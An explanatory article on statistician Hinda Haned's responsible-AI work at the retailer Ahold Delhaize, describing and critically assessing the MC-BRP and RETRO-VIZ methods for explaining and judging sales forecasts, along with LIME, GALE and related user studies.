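# Hinda Haned on responsible AI at the retailer Ahold Delhaize

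## Hinda Haned's role at Ahold Delhaize and the problem of black-box forecasts

Hinda Haned (born 1983) is a statistician who works on responsible AI, the practice of making AI systems fair, understandable and accountable to the people who use them or are affected by them. In 2015 Haned became a data scientist at Ahold Delhaize, the supermarket group that owns Albert Heijn in the Netherlands, Delhaize in Belgium and Food Lion in the United States. There, Haned and colleagues from the University of Amsterdam developed two methods for making sales forecasts easier to understand. MC-BRP explains large forecasting errors after they occur, and RETRO-VIZ estimates how far to trust a forecast before the actual sales are known. Company staff took part in tests of both methods, which are the best-documented part of Haned's work at the retailer. Much less is public about the work on fairness.

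### From DNA profiles to supermarket sales

Haned earned a doctorate in applied statistics at the University of Lyon in 2010, with a thesis on forensic DNA mixtures, which are samples containing DNA from more than one person. From 2010 to 2015, Haned was a research statistician at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, writing statistical models and open-source software for interpreting complex DNA profiles. In both this job and the later work on forecasts, a statistician produces a number that someone else, usually not a statistician, has to act on.

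Haned was lead data scientist at Ahold Delhaize from 2015 and principal scientist from 2018. In September 2018 the University of Amsterdam (2018) announced that Haned had also become professor by special appointment of Data Science. An outside body endows this kind of chair, in this case the Bèta Plus Foundation, and the appointment dates from 10 July 2018, according to the university's register entry *prof. dr. H. Haned, 1983*. The chair's purpose was to find best practices for the safe and responsible use of machine learning. According to the announcement, this requires designers, for example, to keep hidden bias in the training data from producing inaccurate or unfair outcomes for a group of people, and to make an algorithm's outputs explainable to both decision makers and the people whom the decisions affect.

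Haned had left Ahold Delhaize by the time the RETRO-VIZ paper, *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor* (de Bie, Lucic and Haned, 2021), appeared. The MC-BRP paper, *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020), still listed the company as Haned's affiliation. The RETRO-VIZ paper listed only the University of Amsterdam, though according to its acknowledgements part of the research took place "while Kim de Bie and Hinda Haned were employed at Ahold Delhaize". By 13 April 2021 Haned was at Janssen Biologics, a company in Leiden, according to *(Gender) Diversity and Inclusion in Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2021), a notice for an online panel. Haned's job there was Senior Lead Data Analytics, according to TU Wien's speaker page, *Hinda Haned*.

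Haned kept the chair through these moves. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that Haned was one of three directors of the Civic AI Lab, where the City of Amsterdam and the city's two universities study how AI can promote equal opportunity. Haned also founded Owls & Arrows, which Bruegel's profile *Hinda Haned* describes as a company for data science consultancy and algorithmic auditing. In *Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI*, Haned describes a more recent project, the Data Analytics Functionality Index, a label that rates how well a data project can solve its intended problem.

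### What goes into a sales forecast

A sales forecast of the kind Haned worked on starts from a table. Each row is one store in one period, and each column holds a feature, an input to the model such as the store's floor area or its advertising spend. The table that Lucic and colleagues used had 45 features. A regression model is a rule that predicts a number, in this case sales, from the features in a row. A model that predicts a category, such as "spam" or "not spam", is a classifier. The analyst fits the rule to past periods, whose sales are known, and then applies it to new ones.

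In an invented example, a simple model forecasts a store's monthly sales as €200,000, plus €500 for every square metre of floor, plus €10 for every euro of advertising. A store with 1,500 square metres and €10,000 of advertising gets a forecast of €1,050,000. If it sells €900,000 worth of goods, the prediction error is €150,000. An analyst can look for the cause by checking each term of the formula by hand. If the store had closed 300 square metres for rebuilding that month and nobody had updated the recorded floor area, those 300 square metres, at €500 each, would account for the whole error.

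Lucic and colleagues describe the models that Ahold Delhaize had in production as autoregressive, which means that they predict the next value of a series from earlier values, such as next month's sales from the sales of previous months. Such models leave a lot of information unused, but they are simple enough for anyone to follow.

The more complex alternative in the MC-BRP study was gradient boosting. The software builds a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "is the floor area above 1,200 square metres?", with a number at the end of each branch. It then adds more trees, often a hundred or more, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. The sum can capture patterns that the formula above cannot, for instance that advertising raises sales in large stores but has little effect in small ones. However, the model no longer has a single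 number for the effect of floor area. A person can read any one of the trees but cannot follow a hundred at once, which makes the model a black box.

### Why analysts held back

People at Ahold Delhaize were interested in such models but reluctant to adopt them. Lucic and colleagues write that analysts and their superiors are hard to convince to adopt a model they regard as a black box, even if it performs better than the one in use. They add that the problem was most acute for the company when a complex model produced a forecast very far from actual sales. De Bie and colleagues give a similar account of "a large international retailer headquartered in the Netherlands", which they do not name in the body of the paper but which is easy to identify from the acknowledgements. Stakeholders there liked the prospect of better overall performance on tasks such as forecasting sales or the effect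 of an upcoming promotion, but worried that they would find it harder to tell how and when the model was making mistakes.

Both descriptions come from people who worked at or with the company, so they had good access, but they also had to show why their method was needed. Neither paper reports interviews or the number of analysts who objected, so it is hard to say how widespread the reluctance was.

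Reluctance did not keep complex forecasting out of the group, so these accounts should not be read as a picture of it today. Xebia, an IT contractor, describes a machine-learning system at Albert Heijn that produces over a billion forecasts a day, one for each item in each store for up to 50 days ahead. Xebia says that gaining the trust of stakeholders there was "an ongoing effort and process". Perry reports in *Delhaize Boosts Grocery Forecast Accuracy with SymphonyAI Replenishment Platform* that Delhaize uses AI-driven demand forecasting for 600 affiliated stores in Belgium. Both systems forecast demand in order to restock shelves, which is a different task from predicting a whole store's monthly sales.

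### Algorithm aversion

The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied a related reluctance in *Algorithm Aversion*. They cite decades of research in which statistical formulas predicted better than human experts, including a meta-analysis of 136 studies that found an average advantage of 10%. People often choose the human forecaster anyway. Dietvorst and his colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

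They tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students and the true results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to ten dollars. The model was the better choice for all of them. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% larger in a later task about airline passengers in US states.

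Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were nevertheless less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four studies that made the comparison, while seeing the human err lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the smaller of the two airline studies, the drop was no longer statistically significant when the analysis was limited to people who had seen the model do better (p = 0.111), though it was in a replication with 1,036 participants.

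Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. This side finding is relevant to a company's analysts, since Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. They warn, however, that the comparison is between separate experiments.

Lucic and colleagues cite this research as a reason for explaining errors, but it only partly fits the situation at Ahold Delhaize. Dietvorst and colleagues count any forecasting formula as an algorithm, so the autoregressive models the company already used are algorithms too, and they also make mistakes. The participants chose between a person and a formula, whereas the analysts had to choose between a formula they could read and one they could not. The experiments also did not vary how much of the model's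 workings participants could see, so they give no evidence that an explanation would have kept anyone from abandoning it. The MC-BRP study was designed to test that hypothesis.

In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A retailer could therefore let analysts adjust forecasts instead of explaining the model to them.

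### How LIME explains a single forecast

Haned and co-authors chose to explain the forecasts, and they built on an existing technique. A local explanation shows why a model made one particular prediction, such as the forecast for one store in one month, rather than how the model works as a whole. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known way to produce a local explanation. LIME works on any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

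Suppose that a black-box model has produced the forecast of €1,050,000 for the store above. LIME makes many altered copies of the store's row: one with 1,450 square metres and €11,000 of advertising, one with 1,700 square metres and €9,000, and so on. (For a text, it removes words instead of changing numbers.) It runs every copy through the black box and records the forecast. It then weights each copy by its closeness to the real store, so that a near-twin counts almost fully and a hypermarket hardly at all. Finally it fits a simple linear model to the weighted copies. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

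Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where *z* runs over the copies, *f* is the black box and π(z) is the weight for closeness. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short enough to read.

The weights of *g* are the explanation. If they are €400 per square metre and €2 per euro of advertising, the black box's forecasts for stores similar to this one rise by roughly those amounts with each extra square metre or euro of advertising. For a store of 4,000 square metres, the weight on floor area might be close to zero, because the model's sales forecasts level off at that size. With 5,000 copies and a model of 1,000 trees, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to compute an explanation.

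Their most telling example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. A reader could see this flaw immediately from the explanation but not from the accuracy figure.

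LIME has weaknesses that matter to a forecaster. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the black box is highly non-linear even for inputs close to those of the store in question, no linear model will describe it well. They call LIME fairly robust to the randomness in its sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies several sources of uncertainty in how LIME explanations are fitted. The weights also describe the model, which may be wrong about shoppers. A weight of €2 on advertising means that the forecast would rise by €2 for another euro spent, but actual sales might not rise.

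### What the public record can show

Research papers are the most reliable evidence about Haned's years at the company. They describe the methods in enough detail to reproduce them, provide public code, and report how participants performed. They do not report that Ahold Delhaize used either method day to day, and de Bie and colleagues state that their employers do not necessarily share the views in their paper.

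Slides and essays are evidence of what Haned thinks and teaches, but they do not establish that a team at Ahold Delhaize carried out the checks Haned recommends. The University of Amsterdam's *Inaugural lecture Hinda Haned* (2019) links to slides and a video from October of that year, when Haned was still at the retailer. In *Defining and mitigating algorithmic bias* (2021), Haned promises "a practitioner's perspective", but the slides date from after the move to Janssen and carry the university's name.

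Statements by the company and its partners mostly describe what they intend to do. In April 2018 the University of Amsterdam (2018) announced a joint laboratory in which seven PhD students would study "socially responsible algorithms" for recommendations and transparent AI for managing the flow of goods. The lab has since closed, and ICAI, the national network it belonged to, lists it as completed on its page *AIRLab*. *Our Growing Together strategy*, part of Ahold Delhaize's annual report for 2025, describes AI as advancing "from pilots to scaled deployment". According to the investor Robeco's *Ahold Delhaize Annual General Meeting 2026* (2026), management answered a question about ethics by saying that the group introduced an AI policy in 2025, with guardrails that cover transparency, customer trust and the use of data. Management did not explain who reviews a model under the policy or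 by what test, and did not connect the policy to Haned, who had left the company about four years earlier.

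## Explaining why a sales forecast went badly wrong

When a forecast misses a store's sales by a wide margin, an analyst wants to know what was unusual about the store. MC-BRP (Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions) gives a contrastive explanation, which compares the large error with a reasonable forecast. For each of five features, it shows the store's actual value and the range of values that would have led the model to a reasonable forecast.

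Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) first presented the method in a workshop paper, *Contrastive Explanations for Large Errors in Retail Forecasting Predictions*. The fuller 2020 conference paper won a best paper award. Its first author, Lučić (2022), made it a chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, which Haned co-supervised and Ahold Delhaize helped fund.

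### How MC-BRP works

The method starts with a rule for which errors count as large. Sort all the errors on the test data by size. A quarter of them lie below the first quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the third quartile, Q3. An error is large if it exceeds

Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

Suppose that Q1 is €20,000 and Q3 is €60,000. The threshold is then €120,000, so the invented store's €150,000 shortfall against its forecast would count as a large error. In the company's data, 4% of predictions had large errors.

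For each large error, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run LIME on the forecast and keep the five features that matter most in its linear model.
2. Take one of the five and find its normal limits among the stores with reasonable predictions. The upper limit follows the formula above, and the lower one is its mirror image, Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).
3. Make 10,000 copies of the store's row. In each copy, replace that one feature with a random value from between the limits.
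4. Run the copies through the black-box model. Keep those whose new forecast is close enough to the store's actual sales that the error would no longer be large.
5. Do the same for the other four features, which makes 50,000 copies in all.
6. For each feature, take the mean of its values in the kept copies. The reasonable range runs from one standard deviation below the mean to one above.
7. Compute the Pearson correlation between the feature and the new forecasts. This number runs from −1 to 1, and its sign gives the trend that the user sees.

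Step 4 compares the new forecasts with what the real store sold, so the ranges describe the kind of store for which the model would have forecast roughly that amount.

### One store's explanation

Lucic and colleagues give this example of an explanation from the company's data. The last column is a calculation from their figures.

| Feature | Store's value | Reasonable range | Above the range by |
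|---|---|---|---|
| Total contract hours | 9,628 | 4,140–6,565 | 47% |
| Advertising costs | 18,161 | 8,290–15,322 | 19% |
| Number of transactions | 97,332 | 51,219–75,600 | 29% |
| Total headcount | 226 | 95–153 | 48% |
| Floor surface | 2,014 | 972–1,725 | 17% |

All five trends are positive, so lower values would have lowered the forecast. Lower values would also have made it reasonable, so the original forecast must have been too high. The model overestimated how much a store this large and this heavily staffed would sell. Contract hours and headcount are furthest out of range, so an analyst might start by checking whether the staffing figures are right.

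The trend's label for each feature, "As input increases, sales increase", is easy to misread because the trend, like LIME's weights, describes the model's forecasts rather than actual sales. It isn't advice about what to change, either. If the company cut this store's headcount to 150, the forecast would probably fall towards the store's actual sales, but the table gives no reason to think the store would sell more. Lučić makes a similar point about counterfactual explanations in general, calling the changes they suggest "candidate changes, not absolute solutions".

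Each copy also differs from the real store in only one of the five features. In practice, a store that reduces its headcount reduces its contract hours too, and the table cannot show what the model would forecast if both changed together.

### The data, and why LIME was not enough

The company's dataset held 45,628 observations from 563 stores, taken every four weeks from 2010 to 2015. After cleaning the data, Lucic and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on 21,415 observations from 2010–2013 and tested it on 12,239 from 2014–2015. They report an R² of 0.96, meaning the model accounted for 96% of the variation in sales. That is high, but much of the variation is probably between large and small stores, which is easy to predict from floor area or headcount. A retailer also knows the number of transactions only after a period ends. If the transaction counts came from the same four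 weeks as the sales, the model was estimating sales rather than forecasting them.

The researchers first tried LIME alone and found that it selected almost the same features whether or not the forecast was good. Advertising costs had a share of 18.8% among large errors and 18.7% among reasonable predictions. For contract hours, the shares were 17.5% and 17.9%. The largest gap, for the month of the year, was 1.5 percentage points. The paper describes these as shares of predictions, but they add up to about 95%, so they look more like shares of the places in LIME's top-five feature lists. LIME's linear model also made its own errors, which were large when sales figures were in the millions and hard to separate from the forecast errors that needed explaining.

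Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, later proved that LIME cannot take the size of an error into account. Subtracting the actual sales from every forecast before fitting the linear model, so that LIME explains the error instead of the forecast, leaves the weights unchanged. The actual sales are one fixed number, so subtracting them only moves the whole linear model down. LIME therefore gives the same explanation whether the store sold €900,000 or €1,050,000. They also proved this for Shapley values, a popular alternative that divides a prediction among the features according to their average contributions.

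MC-BRP avoids this problem in step 4, where it uses the actual sales. But it still relies on LIME in step 1, so it picks the five features without regard to the error. If a feature outside those five caused the error, the explanation will omit it. The researchers note that other methods could pick the features, but Shapley values, the alternative they cite, also disregard the error.

### Do unusual values explain large errors?

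MC-BRP is based on the assumption that large errors come from feature values that were uncommon in the training data. To check this, Lucic and colleagues generated explanations for every prediction in the test set. All five features were outside their reasonable ranges in 48% of large errors and 24% of reasonable predictions. They conclude that the explanations are "at least somewhat able to distinguish" the two, which seems fair.

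The difference is less useful for identifying large errors than it looks, because such errors are rare. In 1,000 predictions, 40 would be large errors and 960 would be reasonable. All five features would be out of range in about 19 of the 40 and about 230 of the 960. The chance that a forecast was badly wrong for a store with all five out of range is therefore 19 in 249, or about 8%. (This calculation is not in the paper.) That is about twice the base rate of 4%, but most forecasts for such stores are still reasonable. Unusual values may have contributed to a particular error, but they are seldom enough to cause one.

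Store size could account for part of the pattern. The threshold for a large error is the same sum of money for every store. An 8% error is €160,000 at a store that sells €2 million and €40,000 at one that sells €500,000, so only the bigger store's error exceeds the invented threshold of €120,000. Big stores also have high values for floor area, headcount and contract hours, so some of the "unusual" values may reflect only the store's size. A percentage threshold might have produced different errors to explain.

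### What the explanations did for their users

The 2020 paper tested the explanations on 75 people. Some were practitioners at Ahold Delhaize, in jobs ranging from data science and human resources strategy to senior management, and the rest were researchers from the University of Amsterdam. Everyone took a short tutorial on predictive modelling, then saw a plot of predicted against actual sales and a pie chart of how often large errors occurred. Next, 44 people worked with MC-BRP explanations, while a control group of 31 saw none.

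The 44 answered three questions with right and wrong answers. Two of them gave a store's features and the explanation, and asked whether the model had made a large error. On each, 84.1% answered correctly. The remaining question also revealed that the error was large and asked how the inputs should change to produce a reasonable forecast, which 75.0% got right. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different figures. They match the workshop version, which had 42 people in this group.)

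These scores show that most people could read the table. Guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so 84.1% is clearly better than chance. But people would naturally answer by checking whether the store's values lie outside the ranges, and on the company's real mix of stores that check would raise far more false alarms than true ones. The control group did not answer these questions, which people in trials had found confusing when they had no explanation or one from LIME. The study therefore cannot show how much MC-BRP improved scores.

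Both groups rated four statements before and after the main task. People who had seen MC-BRP explanations were significantly more likely than the control group to agree with "I understand why the model makes large errors in predictions." The groups did not differ significantly on the other three statements, which were about trusting the model, supporting its use and finding its outputs mostly reasonable.

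Understanding the errors did not make people more willing to adopt the model. This result mattered most to the company, since the aim was to overcome people's reluctance to use a model after seeing it err. It does not necessarily mean the explanations failed, because someone who learns that a model struggles with large, heavily staffed stores may have good reason not to trust it there. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. With groups of 44 and 31, a rise in agreement from 50% to 70% would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten, by a standard calculation that is not in the paper.

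Practitioners know the stores and researchers are more likely to know the models, so the two might have reacted differently. According to Lučić, the explanations helped both understand why large errors occur but did not change their trust or confidence in the model. This makes it less likely that the researchers alone produced the overall result. However, splitting 75 people by background and by group leaves an average of about 19 in each subgroup, too few to detect anything but large differences between practitioners and researchers.

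The study design has two other weaknesses. The researchers recruited the two groups one after the other instead of dividing a single pool at random, so the groups may have differed from the start, although their initial ratings of the four statements were similar. The control group also saw no explanation. People may feel they understand an error better after reading almost any plausible account of it, so only a comparison with another explanation method could show whether MC-BRP's ranges made the difference.

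Methods suitable for comparison with MC-BRP appeared later. Idé and Abe propose "likelihood compensation", which searches for the change to a case's inputs that would make the observed outcome most likely under the model. Like MC-BRP, it uses the true outcome, but it considers all the inputs together and does not need the training data. In *Explaining Bad Forecasts in Global Time Series Models*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2021) combine anomaly detection with explanation methods to find out when and why a forecast should not be trusted.

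### From single predictions to the whole model

Haned and two other researchers at the University of Amsterdam also looked for a way to explain a model's behaviour in general. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) examined ways to combine many local explanations into one ranking of features. They called these methods GALE and worked with text, where the features are words.

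LIME's inventors had already suggested a way to do this. For each word, add up the sizes of its weights in all the explanations and take the square root:

I = √(Σ |W|)

A common word can score highly on this measure even if it hardly affects any prediction. In an invented set of customer reviews, "the" occurs in 400 texts with a weight of 0.01 each time, and "refund" occurs in 5 with a weight of 0.40. The sum is 4 for "the" and 2 for "refund", so "the" ranks as more important.

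| Word | Square root of the sum | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "refund" | 1.41 | 0.40 | 1.41 |

One remedy is to divide the sum by the number of texts in which the word occurs, which gives the average in the table. When there are many categories, this average can understate a word's importance in some of them. "Pitcher" may be decisive in posts about baseball but irrelevant in posts about kitchenware, and the kitchenware posts lower its average.

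Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also propose a homogeneity-weighted score. They measure how evenly a word's importance is spread over the categories, using Shannon entropy, H, which is zero when all of it falls in one category and highest when it is spread equally. They then multiply the original score by

1 − (H − Hmin) / (Hmax − Hmin)

where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. If "the" is equally important in positive and negative reviews, the multiplier is 0. If "refund" occurs only in negative ones, it is 1.

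They tested the rankings on two neural networks. One classified 3,000 sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy, and the other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy. They deleted the highest-ranked words from each text one by one and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. A good ranking should produce a steep fall at once. The original LIME ranking did no better than random deletion for the first few words, and only slightly better overall. Both alternatives produced a much steeper fall. The average did slightly better on the reviews, and the homogeneity-weighted score did better on the newsgroups, as expected with 20 categories.

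GALE has not been shown to work on sales forecasts. The paper contains no retail data and no user study, and van der Linden and colleagues write that regression would need different ways of combining explanations. In text, one word may occur in 400 documents and another in 5, but every store in a sales table has a floor area. A sales forecast also has no categories over which to compute entropy. The paper's warning still applies: a list of a model's "most important features" depends on how someone added up the explanations.

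### How reliable LIME is

MC-BRP and GALE both start from LIME's output, so they inherit its faults. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME with two other methods on 32 datasets. LIME's explanations changed little when the input changed slightly, and much less than those of Kernel SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. But they often failed to describe the model. The researchers altered features to test whether those with large weights moved the prediction most, and scored the explanations from −1 to 1. For cases that every model predicted correctly, LIME's average score ranged from −0.08 to 0.28, depending on the models' accuracy, while Kernel SHAP's ranged from 0.28 to 0.57.

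More worryingly for MC-BRP, LIME scored lower in eight of the ten accuracy bands when every model had made a wrong prediction. However, the models were classifiers, and LIME's settings may have contributed to the low scores. Pereira and colleagues used only 200 altered copies per explanation and think the results depend on how wide a neighbourhood LIME samples.

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations noisier than exact Shapley values in tests on customer churn, credit and staff turnover. This may be compatible with the earlier result in LIME's favor, since Kernel SHAP with 200 samples is itself a noisy approximation of Shapley values. On all three datasets, LIME was also less stable with each of three gradient boosting models than with a random forest, another model built from many trees. The forecasts that MC-BRP explained came from gradient boosting. *Regional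 Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME can give different results each time it runs. Its random copies also ignore the connections between features, so a copy might combine a large headcount with very few contract hours.

In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 40 variants of LIME designed to correct such faults. They sort the faults into five kinds: copies that represent the case's neighbourhood badly, a linear model that does not match the black box, explanations that people find hard to interpret, results that vary from run to run, and slow computation. Correcting one fault can worsen another. One variant, G-LIME, uses GALE's averaged score to make its explanations more stable. However, about half of the variants have no public code, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. A retailer wanting a more dependable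 first step for MC-BRP would therefore have little evidence for choosing among the variants.

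## Judging a sales forecast before the true sales are known

MC-BRP needs a store's actual sales, so an analyst can use it only after the forecast period has ended. By then the company has ordered stock and planned shifts based on the forecast. De Bie and colleagues developed RETRO-VIZ for use before the actual sales are known. RETRO scores how well a forecast agrees with similar cases in the training data, and VIZ plots those cases.

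Some models produce a confidence estimate with each prediction, but these estimates can be unreliable, and a company may not want to rebuild a model already in production to get them. RETRO works with any regression model because it needs only the model's predictions and training data. All the inputs must be numbers.

### How the score works

The idea comes from the Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2018 for classifiers. It rests on the assumption that similar cases should receive similar predictions. RETRO applies this to numerical forecasts as follows:

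1. Run the model on its own training data and drop the 10% of cases with the largest errors. The rest form the reference set. If the model never learned to handle a certain kind of store, most stores of that kind drop out, and a new one will have no close neighbours.
2. If there are more than 15 features, compress them to 10, because nearest-neighbour methods work poorly with many features. A small neural network that learns to predict the outcome does the compression.
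3. Find the *K* cases in the reference set that are closest to the new one.
4. Compute d₁, the mean distance to these neighbours.
5. Compute d₂, the gap between the forecast and the neighbours' mean actual outcome.
6. Combine the two, where β sets their relative weight and is normally 0.5:

R = −(β · d₁ + (1 − β) · d₂)

An optional last step rescales R to run from 0 to 1. A higher score means a more trustworthy forecast.

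The invented store from earlier has a forecast of €1,050,000. In this example, *K* is 3, the features share a common scale and sales are in millions of euros. (With sales in single euros, d₂ could be tens of thousands and far outweigh d₁.) The three nearest stores are at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so d₁ is 0.3. They sold €0.98 million, €1.02 million and €1.09 million, which averages €1.03 million, so d₂ is 0.02. The score before rescaling is −(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02) = −0.16. The table compares this forecast with two less trustworthy ones.

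| Case | d₁ | d₂ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary store, forecast of €1.05 million | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Same store, forecast of €1.85 million | 0.3 | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| Store unlike any in the data, forecast of €1.05 million | 1.5 | 0.02 | −0.76 |

The first forecast has the best score but was €150,000 too high. If an outdated floor area of 1,500 square metres caused the error, RETRO compared the store with others that really were that size.

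De Bie and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it agrees with the training data and correct if it is close to the true value. Because of faulty records or chance, a prediction can be one without the other. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data or a better model could fill, and aleatoric when it comes from randomness, such as the roll of a die. RETRO addresses only epistemic uncertainty. If a burst water main shuts the street outside a store for a week, the forecast for that week will be wrong however well it matches past cases.

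### Reading the plot

VIZ plots the comparison because an analyst can't tell from a single number what is odd about a forecast. The plot has a vertical axis for each feature and one for sales. Each store is a line that crosses every axis at the store's value. The new store's line is red and its neighbours' lines are blue. On the sales axis, the red line marks the forecast and the blue lines mark the neighbours' actual sales.

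The paper's examples come from a model of store sales with five inputs: advertising spend, competition, floor area, an earnings index and mean tenure. One example is a large store with a score of 0.091. The store's red line runs apart from its neighbours' blue lines on the feature axes because even the nearest neighbours are not much like it. The model is therefore extrapolating, and an analyst might look for a comparable store elsewhere or use a simpler estimate.

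A second forecast scores almost as low, at 0.120, for a different reason. The red line runs close to the blue ones on the features but ends far above them on sales. The model has data on many similar stores, yet it predicts much higher sales than any of them achieved. In the third example, which scores 0.874, the red line stays among the blue ones throughout.

### Whether low scores go with large errors

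De Bie and colleagues tested the score in 117 settings, each combining a dataset with a model. The datasets had between 4 and 100 features, and one of them held the company's store sales. The researchers set up each test so that errors would come mainly from one of three causes: the model was too simple for the data, it had memorised noise in the training data, or the data it was used on differed systematically from its training data. The third cause is called distributional shift. A retailer would cause such a shift by training a model on suburban supermarkets and then using it for small shops in city centres.

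The correlation between score and error was negative in all 117 settings, as it should be, and averaged −0.561. The score therefore accounts for roughly 31% of the variation in errors. That is enough to help an analyst decide which forecasts to check first, but many low-scoring forecasts will be accurate and some high-scoring ones will be inaccurate. Neither the cause of error nor the number of features made a clear difference.

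RETRO worked less well for models built from decision trees, because a tree can only predict values derived from outcomes in its training data. Its forecasts are therefore always close to what similar stores sold, so d₂ is always fairly small and the score depends almost entirely on d₁. This is a drawback for a retailer, because gradient boosting, the complex model in the MC-BRP study, is built from trees.

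The results on the company's own data are more encouraging on this point. Under distributional shift, the correlations for four of the five models lay between −0.61 and −0.78, and two of those four were tree-based. For linear regression, the correlation was only −0.062, so the score is almost useless as a guide to that model's errors. Its average correlation across the datasets was −0.627, so nobody could have predicted this failure from the general results. The failure matters less because the company wanted help with complex models rather than simple ones. Still, a team that wants to use RETRO should first check it against its own past forecasts.

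These tests also leave out much of what makes retail forecasting hard. The researchers chose causes of error that better models could remove, but real sales also vary by chance. They leave time series and categorical inputs, such as a store's format, to future work. Ahold Delhaize's production models were time-series models.

### What company staff made of the plots

The user study involved 41 data scientists and analysts at the company. In the first part, they saw three pairs of plots, without scores, and picked the more trustworthy forecast in each pair. For each pair, between 92.7% and 97.6% chose correctly. The participants then explained in their own words why each of three other forecasts did or did not seem trustworthy.

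| What the plot showed | Gave the right reason |
|---|---|
| Forecast far from what similar stores sold | 68.3% |
| Store unlike those in the training data | 82.9% |
| Forecast in line with similar stores | 75.6% |

Most participants (87.8%) agreed that the plots would be useful in operations. Only 34.1% agreed that a plot gave them all the information they needed to judge a forecast, while 43.9% disagreed. De Bie and colleagues were not surprised, since users must rely on their own expertise to decide whether a deviation is a problem and what to do about it.

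The high scores show that staff can read the plot, but not that they can use it to spot bad forecasts. In each pair, the forecast with the better RETRO score counted as the right answer, whether or not it had the smaller error. The score and the plot use the same neighbours, so anyone who noticed which red line stayed closer to the blue ones would answer correctly. The study also had no control group, so it cannot show whether staff would have done as well with a plain table of similar stores.

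Worryingly, 63.4% of the 41 participants agreed that the plot "shows me how accurate the prediction is", which it cannot do before the actual sales are known. De Bie and colleagues count this answer among the favourable results, but they also warn that people must use RETRO-VIZ "with caution to avoid misguided trust", because a trustworthy prediction is not necessarily correct. The participants worked with data for a living, and store managers would probably find this distinction harder.

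People can also approve of a tool without making better decisions with it. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports an experiment in which people adjusted an algorithm's forecasts. Showing them how the algorithm worked reduced harmful adjustments, but they were most satisfied with the tool that hid this information. Adjustments were worst when people could alter the algorithm's components themselves, so a retailer that tries to win staff over by giving them more control may end up with worse adjustments.

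The usefulness of RETRO-VIZ also depends on what people do after they see a suspicious forecast, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that forecasters make good use of information the algorithm lacks. They seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Their downward adjustments typically helped, though, especially large ones. Brau, Aloysius and Rossiter Hofer had more favourable results in two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations at a multinational retailer that was moving to AI forecasts. According to Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, managers consistently corrected errors in the right direction, but they interpreted an algorithm's performance differently when it was labelled "AI".

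### What demand planners want explained

The participants in the RETRO-VIZ study were not demand planners, the people who turn forecasts into orders and stock levels. Zhu, Christensen and colleagues (2025) interviewed some planners for *Towards Trustworthy AI in Demand Planning* and identified seven needs. Planners want to make better decisions, trust the predictions, understand why the model made them, see how demand changes if a feature changes, find ways to increase demand, test their hunches and control the model. The paper does not give the number of interviews, and the researchers did not test a tool, so the list is a starting point and does not show how common each need is.

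RETRO-VIZ meets the need for trust most directly, by showing past cases that a planner can compare with the new one. It does not show which features drove the forecast or how to increase demand, and planners cannot use it to try out a different advertising budget.

Planners also ask why this month's forecast differs from last month's. *TimeHF 2.0* (2026), on forecasting for large retail supply chains, lists what a user needs to know when a plan changes: which conditions matter, which products and dates are affected, and how the forecast has moved. Microsoft already automates part of these explanations for its server hardware. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), a language model compares successive demand plans and writes an email that explains the changes and points out possible errors. Planners used to spend several days on the work with data scientists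 and engineers. RETRO-VIZ would not help here because it compares a store with other cases, not with its own previous forecast.

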